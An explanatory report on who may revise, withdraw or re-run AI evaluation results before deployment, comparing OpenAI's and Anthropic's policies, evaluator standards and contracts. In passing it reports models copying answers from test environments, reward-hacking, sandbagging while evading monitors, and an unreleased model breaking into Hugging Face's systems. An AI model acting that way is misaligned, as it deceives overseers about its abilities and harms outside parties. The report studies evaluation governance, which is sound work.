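# Who May Revise, Withdraw or Re-run an AI Evaluation Result Before Deployment

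## What an evaluation result is and what it means to change one

Developers of advanced AI models test them before release, both to measure how useful they are and to find out whether they could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. The developer usually runs many of these tests itself. It may also give access to a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests the model or checks the developer's tests. Governments sometimes test models too. The results help determine whether the model is released and with what safeguards. The public mostly sees them in a system card, a document in which the developer describes the results and the model's safeguards.

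An evaluation score can be wrong, for example because a task lacks a file it needs or the model found the answer key. It can also depend on a setting that nobody recorded. Someone then has to choose between correcting the score, retracting it and running the test again, and that choice can determine whether a release goes ahead. No single rule determines who makes that choice. Company policies, contracts with testers, product law and government orders each cover some cases. Consistent testing practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from NIST, the US standards agency.

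### One test, from start to gate

In a hypothetical test, a developer freezes a snapshot, or fixed version, of a nearly finished model. An outside evaluator gets access to the snapshot and sets it 100 hacking tasks, each with a goal that a computer can check, such as reading a protected file. The model works through a harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control software that let it type a command, see the result and try again. The evaluator's staff spend a week on elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best possible performance, and they tune their prompts on separate practice tasks. In the final run, the model solves 52 of the 100 tasks.

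The evaluation result is that 52 together with the conditions that produced it. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the plan of a group that compares biological tests across countries, defines a result as a description of how a specified system performed under a specified procedure. The system includes the model and its instructions, settings, tools and safeguards. The procedure covers the tasks, the evaluator's access, the resources spent on elicitation, the scoring and the baseline for comparison. Changing any of these conditions can change the score, even if the model stays the same. NTI gives the example of a model's reasoning effort, which an evaluator may set to "high" or "max" and may not report.

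These effects can be large. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking test in which Britain's AI Security Institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top budget. A score of "52 out of 100" reported without test conditions such as the token budget is therefore hard to interpret and nearly impossible to correct.

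A result also depends on which snapshot of the model was tested. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, asks for snapshots as close as possible to the version the public will get, and also for snapshots without safety filters, to see what the model could do if someone got around them. These can produce quite different results under one model name. The score itself also needs an agreed primary record. The co-founder of ARC Prize, a testing foundation, gave one of its scores as 66% in a post, while the foundation's published table had 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* resolved the mismatch by treating the foundation's blog as the primary record.

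The model in our example scored 52. Under the developer's safety policy, a model that solves at least half the tasks may have reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. A committee at the company looks at the score, reads some transcripts, asks a few security experts and concludes that the model has crossed the threshold. That conclusion is a determination, which is a judgement that people draw from results. It can differ from what the score alone suggests. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, test results inform the determination, but the company also weighs all the other evidence, including how sound the tests were.

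In August 2026, OpenAI determined that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is the higher of the two danger levels in its policy. OpenAI announced the determination in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), basing it on new internal test results and expert assessments. People had to make this judgment, since no scoring program outputs "cannot rule out". A low score would not have settled the matter automatically either. As NTI points out, poor performance is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the elicitation was good enough.

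The next step is the deployment gate, where release must wait until stated conditions are met. The developer's leadership would ordinarily make this decision, but a law could give a government agency the final say. The agency might then block a model that the committee thought safe, or approve one that has crossed the threshold if its safeguards look strong.

Under its contract, only the evaluator can change the 52. The committee has authority over the determination, and the agency controls the release. If the agency thinks 52 is too low, it can refuse the release, but it cannot change the figure in the evaluator's report to 60. If the evaluator publishes a correction, the committee does not have to meet again unless a document requires it to.

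Parts of this split already exist. The security firm Irregular tested Astra on tasks that included attacks on current commercial software, and published its own scores and test settings in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI remained responsible for judging Astra against OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also divides power within the company. An internal advisory group makes the determination and recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides.

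### Revising, withdrawing and re-running

To revise a recorded result or determination is to change it while leaving it in force. For example, the evaluator's staff might read the transcripts and find that in 4 of the 52 successes the model copied the answer from a file left in the test environment. They would then strike those four and lower the score to 48 without running the model again.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, revised its estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that it can complete at a given reliability. The first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from cheating, and discounting these lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

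The invented score of 48 is below the halfway line, so the committee might now reverse its determination. But a colleague then discovers that six of the 100 tasks were impossible because of a missing file, and the model failed all six. Without them, the score is 48 out of 94, or 51%, which is back over the line. Both corrections are legitimate, but whoever has the power to revise a result can also choose which errors to look for. An evaluator who looked only for cheating could defend every change it made and still give the committee a different answer from one who looked only for broken tasks.

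Developers revise published figures too. When OpenAI launched Astra, its announcement first listed a hallucination rate (roughly, how often the model makes things up) of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the figure had changed to 2% a few hours later. OpenAI told the magazine that its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the performance available to users. The Next Web reported that the figure later went back to 4.2%.

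Withdrawing a result, report or certificate means declaring that it no longer stands. Suppose the evaluator learns that the developer had connected it to the wrong snapshot, an older and weaker one. Rescoring cannot fix this, because the score of 52 came from a model that nobody plans to release. The evaluator withdraws the result, and the committee has no score until someone produces a new one.

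In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts of mathematical results by an internal model, then withdrew three of them for errors in less than a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). These were research papers, not evaluation results, but withdrawing an evaluation result is the same act.

Re-running an evaluation means repeating a test, on the same model or a changed one, and recording a new result. In the invented case, the evaluator gets the right snapshot, runs the 100 tasks again and records a score of 55. The new result has its own date and conditions, and the old one stays on file, marked as withdrawn. METR re-ran its tests on a larger scale when it expanded its set of tasks and switched to different testing software. OpenAI notes that METR reported the change and then evaluated models again under the new setup, so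 that a difference in scores would reflect the models rather than the software.

Official guidance on re-runs is modest. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises third-party evaluators to document a fault, consider whether it warrants re-running the affected part, and record what they did about it. It also advises them to label their logs so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for the final one. The guidance does not cover the interpretation of results, and therefore does not cover the determination.

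A re-run can give a different score even with the same snapshot, harness and tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model's answers vary between runs even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Suppose the invented model always solves 40 of the tasks, never solves 36, and has an even chance on each of the other 24. It will average 52, but about 15% of runs will score below 50, on the safe side of the line.

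### Withdrawing a result and withdrawing a model

"Withdraw" has a second meaning that causes confusion. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the "withdrawal of an AI system" under the EU's AI Act as any measure meant to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. (A recall goes further and takes the system back from organisations that already have it, or disables it.) Legislators left the definition of withdrawal unchanged when they amended the Act in 2026, as the marked-up text in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 3* shows. The Act also uses the word for certificates, in the European Commission's *Article 44*, where withdrawal makes a document invalid.

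News stories can cause the same confusion, because "withdraw" can mean taking a product away from its users or retracting a claim. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company cut off access to both. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back online by 1 July. A journalist could fairly write that Anthropic "withdrew" its models in June and that OpenAI "withdrew" its manuscripts in October, though only OpenAI retracted a claim. Taking a model offline does not by itself cancel its test scores, and an evaluator can withdraw a score while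 the model stays on sale.

### Who should hold the authority

Outside authority over a release comes in two main forms. With a mandatory certificate, the law forbids sale or use until an authorised body formally finds that the system meets set requirements. In the EU version, a body that withdraws a certificate must give reasons, and the developer can appeal. In a discretionary review, the reviewer decides whether to examine the model, what standard to apply, and what follows. Developers can read the requirements for a certificate in advance, but may be unable to do so for a discretionary review.

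There are four main positions on who should be able to change a result or order a new test:

1. The developer should decide, because it knows the model best and has the fullest access to it.
2. Whoever ran the test should control its result, because a developer has an interest in the score.
3. A certifying body should decide under law, applying requirements that everyone can read beforehand.
4. A government should review models at its discretion, because new dangers may appear faster than anyone can write requirements for them.

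The argument between the first two predates the current models. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, heard both sides when it collected public comments for *Independent Evaluations* (2024). It accepted that companies have better access when they assess their own systems, and that their assessments were then more mature than outside ones. But it thought these assessments were unlikely to be enough, and quoted a commenter who called letting developers certify their own software "a clear conflict of interest".

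Much of the disagreement is about who catches errors. In the invented test, only someone with the transcripts could have spotted the four copied answers, and the developer was more likely than the evaluator to know that it had connected the wrong snapshot. Knowledge of what went wrong is spread across different parties, which is a difficulty for any scheme that gives one party sole power to correct results.

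The four camps also differ on when a repeat is fair. A ban on repeats would leave the results of broken runs in place, while unrestricted repeats would let a developer get a reassuring score without making the model safer. If each run of the invented test had a 15% chance of producing a score below the line, a developer that ran it three times and reported only the lowest score would have a 39% chance of having such a score to report.

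A reader who sees only "48" in a system card cannot tell whether the evaluator removed four cases of cheating or four inconvenient successes. Fortune could catch the change in Astra's hallucination rate because an internet archive had kept copies of a public page. If a company alters a score before it publishes anything, outsiders have no earlier public copy to compare it with.

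## The view that the developer should decide

The first argument for letting the developer decide is that it has access outside evaluators may lack. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to testing a version of each model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, running at its strongest settings with good tools. OpenAI may have to build this version separately from the one it plans to sell, and an outside evaluator can test it only if OpenAI provides it. The developer also knows what went into the training data, so it can best judge whether a high score reflects skill or memorised answers.

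The developer can act sooner as well. In August 2026 OpenAI's staff got alarming test results for Astra over a few days, reached a conclusion one night and announced it the next day, along with a pause in internal work on Astra wherever security controls fell short. An outside body would first have had to learn of the results. When a test is broken, the people who built the harness can often repair it and repeat the run before an outsider has finished reading the logs.

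A model can also be dangerous before release. One that can break into well-defended systems is a hazard inside the company's own network while it is still in training. At that stage there may be no outside evaluator with access and no product for a regulator to approve. Somebody has to decide whether the work can continue, and the developer may be the only party in a position to do so.

The last argument is that the developer is held responsible for the release. If a released model helps someone shut down a hospital, customers and courts will probably blame the developer before they blame the firm that scored the model's tests. A company that has to answer for a release has some claim to the final say on the test results behind it.

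These arguments are strongest for letting the developer run and repeat tests. They are weaker for letting it make the determination, because deciding how much risk is acceptable takes more than knowledge of the model. The leading developers' policies nevertheless keep both jobs inside the company.

### How OpenAI decides

The Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each area. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger with no real precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

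Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before deployment. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. In the invented hacking test, the threshold would be 50 tasks out of 100.

Staff then compile the scores and any observations that affect how to read them into a Capabilities Report. The framework does not specify who writes this report, although the writer can influence much of what the next readers notice. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

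The group has three main options. It can determine that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, it can determine that the model has not crossed it and recommend no further action. Or it can ask for a "deep dive", meaning more evidence from sources such as expert attackers, laboratory studies or independent evaluators. Outsiders therefore supply evidence when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it, but they have no vote.

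If the model has crossed a capability threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the danger could arise, what safeguards are in place and how well they work. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. Its recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or their designee.

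Appendix B of the framework sets out who may overrule whom:

| Who | Powers | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses capability and remaining risk, and recommends what to do | Leadership |
| Leadership | Makes all final decisions, including whether to release | The board |
| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and can require reports from leadership | Not stated |
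| The board | Can reverse a decision or order a different course | Nobody named in the framework |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group taking part. OpenAI states this explicitly and adds that the group has no power to "filibuster".

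The board can block a release, but the framework does not require a release to wait for the board's review. The committee has a right to see how leadership decides and to ask for reports. If the board learns of a bad decision after the model is released, it can still reverse it, but users will already have had access.

Appendix B is unclear about whether the chief executive can overturn the Safety Advisory Group's determination of whether a model has crossed a threshold, or only the recommendation that follows from it. Leadership makes "all final decisions", a phrase broad enough to cover both, but the examples given are about accepting risk and approving releases. The difference may be small in practice, since a chief executive who disagrees with a determination can accept the risk and release the model anyway.

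The framework also has no procedure for revising or withdrawing a recorded score. OpenAI promises to reassess its evaluations as testing methods improve, but does not say who may change a figure once it is in a Capabilities Report. For tests that OpenAI runs itself, that power presumably belongs to the team that ran them and ultimately to leadership.

### When the judgement departs from the score

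OpenAI's determination "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and OpenAI does not treat an indicative threshold as a trigger. The determination can therefore depart from a score in either direction without anyone changing the score first.

The hypothetical model solved 52 tasks, two above the threshold. If the Safety Advisory Group learns that the model copied four of its answers, the group can discount those four without waiting for the evaluator to correct the report. If the model had solved only 45 tasks, the group could still find that it had crossed the threshold if it judged a week of elicitation too short. OpenAI says it regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

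The framework is less explicit about clearing a model that scored above the indicative thresholds. It lists a finding of "not crossed" only for scores below them. But it introduces its list of options with "can include", so the list is not complete, and "holistic judgment" would be an odd phrase for a power that could only make the outcome stricter.

One good reason for this freedom is that a company bound to its scores would have to act on broken tests and accept low scores from a model that was underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when the company's testers pushed it to evade its monitors. For models that can sandbag, the framework calls for either elicitation that overcomes the problem or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do, and both require judgement.

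When the developer decides, outsiders cannot predict the determination from the score, or easily tell whether the judgement is sound or merely convenient for the developer. Publishing the reasons would help. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, though it may redact or summarise it. It also documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary.

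### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Its central document is a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. In-house experts assess the risks and write a draft, which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate, and on any plans for development or release that follow from it.

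They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees whose job is to hold Anthropic to its public mission. They do not normally need approval from either. Outside reviewers comment on some Risk Reports but do not approve them.

There is one exception. If a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead with a model is that competitors' models already pose similar dangers, so its own adds little, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The policy calls this argument "marginal risk analysis".

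Suppose Anthropic's experts find that a new model could help a skilled team design a dangerous virus. If they argue that strong safeguards make misuse unlikely, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report on their own, but if they argue mainly that a rival's model already gives the same help, the board and the Trust must agree. The extra check makes sense there because a developer could use that argument to justify almost any release.

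The exception's weak point is that the policy does not say who decides whether the comparison played a "major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so one of the two people who would lose sole authority seems to decide whether the exception applies. The exception is also written for Risk Reports. When Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not provide for a vote on that analysis by the board or the Trust.

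OpenAI has a comparable clause with different limits. It may lower its own requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The clause does not require the board's approval. OpenAI relies less than Anthropic on a second set of decision-makers and more on conditions and publicity.

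Test scores carry less formal weight at Anthropic. In October 2024 the company stopped using tests specified in advance and began asking for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The current policy has no preset scores either. If an evaluator revised a hacking score from 52 to 48, the result would not cross a preset cutoff, and the revision would matter only as far as it changed the experts' argument.

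A developer can also change a determination by moving the threshold, without changing any result. Anthropic did some of this in July 2026 with its threshold for automated AI research, which is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress roughly doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The company specified that the second condition is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays level. Before then, someone could have concluded from the same measurements that the condition was met.

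There may be nothing wrong with that clarification, and Anthropic listed it in a public changelog. But authority over thresholds matters about as much as authority over scores, and the two companies assign it differently. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Executives therefore need the board's consent to redefine a threshold, though they can usually find that a model is below it without that consent. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides.

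Anthropic has other internal checks. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed the same broad pattern. The company ran early-warning tests with preset alert thresholds. A model that had reached a "critical capability level" could go on general release only after an internal governance body judged the case for its safety adequate. Google has since revised the framework, so the details may have changed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability through internal and external oversight among the elements developers' policies share, though METR cautions that each policy takes its own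 approach.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical, and the company went from suspicion to release in less than four weeks.

The "cannot rule out" announcement came on 7 August 2026. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

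The framework allows for a finding of "cannot rule out", although this is not among the Safety Advisory Group's listed options. OpenAI must add safeguards during development for any model it forecasts will become Critical, even before a formal determination. It did so here by isolating testing environments, tightening network access and monitoring Astra's actions.

The choice of words mattered because the framework has a stricter rule for models that are definitely Critical. OpenAI must stop developing them further until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 document details controls only for High. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra was a Critical risk, and that the framework committed the company to a pause once it had done so. OpenAI's *Pacing model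 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, reported only "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and kept many tasks involving Astra paused until they met new security rules. But some training and testing of Astra continued. The company was also responding to a separate incident in which another of its unreleased models, during a test, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether the partial pause satisfied the framework depends on whether "may meet" counts as reaching the threshold, which the framework also leaves to OpenAI to decide.

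Testing continued in the meantime, and Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The score may overstate Astra's ability because the flaws were already public, and Astra could have seen them or their solutions in training, a problem known as contamination.

OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws discovered more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which it could hardly have memorised.

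OpenAI published the 100% score along with its doubts and recorded a new result on a different test, rather than revising or withdrawing the original. The case shows the developer's advantages, since OpenAI spotted the contamination problem, built a replacement test and ran it within weeks. OpenAI also chose the replacement's contents and scored its own model on it. The published results came from Astra with the special access that OpenAI gives to approved security workers, not from the version that ordinary users get.

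Experts also tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. In the browser, it linked unknown flaws into an attack that could run commands on the underlying computer once the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI judged the results holistically, writing that its investigation "all together" had led it to conclude that they added up to Critical. It gave no score at which they would do so.

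On 1 September, OpenAI announced Astra's Critical designation and said in the same post that the model's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release. The company therefore never publicly classed Astra as Critical without also having judged its safeguards adequate. It had resumed its largest training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place.

The post does not make clear who inside OpenAI made either judgement. The company wrote "we" throughout and mentioned neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the executive who made the final decision. Readers can compare the outcome with the framework, but they cannot check from the post whether each person responsible carried out their role.

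OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It disclosed the sandbagging result the same day. OpenAI stressed that it had got this result by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. The finding still makes low scores from Astra-class models harder to trust, so more depends on the judgement of whoever interprets them.

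The framework that governed all this was out of date by OpenAI's own account. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models became Critical, but it did not do so before Astra. On 18 August it promised to "evolve" the framework, without giving a date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already under way. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on "a framework to codify these practices", meaning written safety arguments before major training runs, but did not say whether this would be the new Preparedness Framework. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version, so the April 2025 text still sets out who decides.

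### The conflict of interest

One objection is that a company profits from releasing the models it judges. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, pays for its work and can reject its advice. The group aims for recommendations that are as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. When the standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a danger, without a numerical threshold, even honest people under commercial pressure can persuade themselves that it has been met. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praised the framework's clearer structure but complained that the sections on safeguards generally gave no required level of assurance. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

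Leadership also controls how many people look for problems. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework guarantees an advisory group, but not a team of any particular size to supply it with evidence.

The Hugging Face incident also undercuts the claim that the developer knows its model best. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had the fullest access to the model and still misjudged it. An outsider might have done no better, but would have had less reason to assume that the existing precautions were enough.

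Developers reply that they do make decisions that cost them money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and says that its security changes caused "great cost and delays" to research. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company later acknowledged that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also voluntarily announced that Astra might be Critical.

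This is evidence that a developer can reach an unwelcome determination and announce it publicly. It is weaker evidence that a developer would let a determination stop a release. The Critical label delayed Astra and led to added safeguards, but the product came out two days after the formal designation. With Astra, OpenAI did not face the harder case, in which a company has a finished, valuable model but cannot get its safeguards to work, and a rival is about to launch.

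Anthropic has a reply for that case, but it is not very reassuring. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead. The argument for the change may well be right, but in making it Anthropic is admitting that competition affects what a developer can promise.

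Neither company presents its own authority as the ideal. OpenAI's leaders have called for common safety standards so that cautious developers do not lose out. Anthropic goes further, writing in the Responsible Scaling Policy itself that its safety recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers. These third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Until such a system exists, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make that judgement about Anthropic's own models.

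## The view that whoever ran the test should control its result

If a developer can edit a report on its own model, a clean report is weak evidence that the model is safe. Suppose outside evaluators check 100 models with a test that never makes mistakes, and find that 20 are dangerous. If the evaluators publish every result, 80 models get clean reports, and all 80 are safe. But if the developers can edit the reports and make half of the bad ones clean, 90 models get clean reports, and 10 of those models (about 11%) are dangerous.

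The developers of the 80 safe models also lose, because readers cannot tell their reports from the edited ones. This gives honest developers a reason to give up the power to edit, even if they never intended to use it.

The evaluator also knows how it got the result. In the invented hacking test, its staff wrote the scoring program and read the transcripts, so they are well placed to judge whether the model copied four of its 52 answers. They can apply the same definition of copying to the next company's model. If developers corrected their own scores, each could use a different definition, and nobody could compare the scores.

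Under this position, the developer can point out mistakes, supply missing facts and publish a reply, but it cannot change the result of 52 without the evaluator's agreement or stop the evaluator from publishing it.

### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written much of this position into a standard called AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations" (version 1, December 2025). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard as a sign of emerging consensus on the conditions that outside evaluators need.

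SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it meets the standard, under five headings:

- **Access and resources.** SecureBio discloses which versions of the model it could test. If its access was too limited to judge something important, it reports that publicly.
- **Conflicts of interest.** It discloses who paid for the work, or that nobody did. It never accepts money that depends on the result, and no developer may control its research.
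- **Analytic autonomy.** It chooses the methods, and it controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports.
- **Transparency.** It publishes its results along with the tests, tools and settings behind them, and explains how any shortage of access or time affected its judgement.
- **Sensitive information.** It withholds details that could help someone cause harm, as well as protected intellectual property, and indicates whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions.

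Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove a result for being unfavourable. If a developer marks both the name of an unreleased product and a sentence that reports a high score on a virology test, SecureBio can remove the name and keep the sentence.

Some cases are harder because the trade secret and the unfavourable finding are partly the same fact, for example if a secret training method makes a model behave dangerously. SecureBio would presumably report the behaviour, leave out the method and disclose whether the omission mattered. Readers would have to trust SecureBio's account of what it removed, but it has less reason than the developer to remove too much.

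SecureBio adds its own practices to AEF-1. When public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes a separate report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also publishes errata when it finds an error or changes its mind. It can therefore revise its published results, but its practices don't specify when it would withdraw a whole report or re-run a test.

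### What the contracts allow

A standard that evaluators adopt does not bind a developer that has not agreed to it. The developer's contract with an evaluator may give the developer much more control over the result.

In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, OpenAI said that outsiders who tested a released model on their own could publish without its approval, but that findings from testing before release needed approval. OpenAI also had the final say over what went into its system cards, though it showed evaluators any summary of their work before publishing it.

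A company naturally controls its own system card. This becomes a problem when the evaluator cannot publish a separate report, because the system card may then be the only public account of the test.

Other developers' answers were not obviously better. xAI had commissioned no outside testing before it released the model in question. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI selected both an option to reproduce an independent report without redactions and options that let it review and redact reports. It declined to name its evaluators, so outsiders could not easily ask them which terms applied.

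OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. One requires OpenAI's written approval before an evaluator publishes its work for research purposes. The evaluator must also leave out confidential information unless OpenAI has expressly permitted its use. Confidential information includes anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using a model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date, and each snapshot counts as a model.

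In the invented test, the score of 52 would therefore be confidential before release. It could stay confidential afterwards if the developer released a snapshot slightly different from the one the evaluator tested. Under the terms in another excerpt, most confidentiality ends after two years, which is a long time in this field, but trade secrets remain confidential.

OpenAI said that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that METR, Irregular and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, had all published reports after such a review. The accuracy check is useful because the developer may notice that the evaluator tested the wrong snapshot, but a right to comment would be enough for that. A right to approve lets the developer hold back a report until the evaluator accepts the developer's view of a disputed score.

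In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators working inside the company should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for such evaluators a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications.

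Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models operate. Applying the restriction to new firms is odd. A new evaluator may well make more mistakes, but it also has less reputation to lose by giving in to the developer, and readers have less reason to trust a report that the developer has approved.

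OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. As described, these terms are a real change from the 2025 excerpts.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors", which would work with its internal models and systems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

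| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase, with a further assessment still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of some of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, and no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
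| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms resemble SecureBio's practices on redaction. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

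The terms are stricter for what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the assessment.

### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

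Under a separate arrangement, outsiders review Anthropic's reasoning in its Risk Reports, without necessarily testing a model themselves. They control their own commentary, and the Risk Report remains Anthropic's.

Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it must consult its board and get the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Reviewers need reasons to be candid and experience with tests for dangerous abilities. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income and reputation. Neither the people who conduct the review nor their superiors may have a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic.

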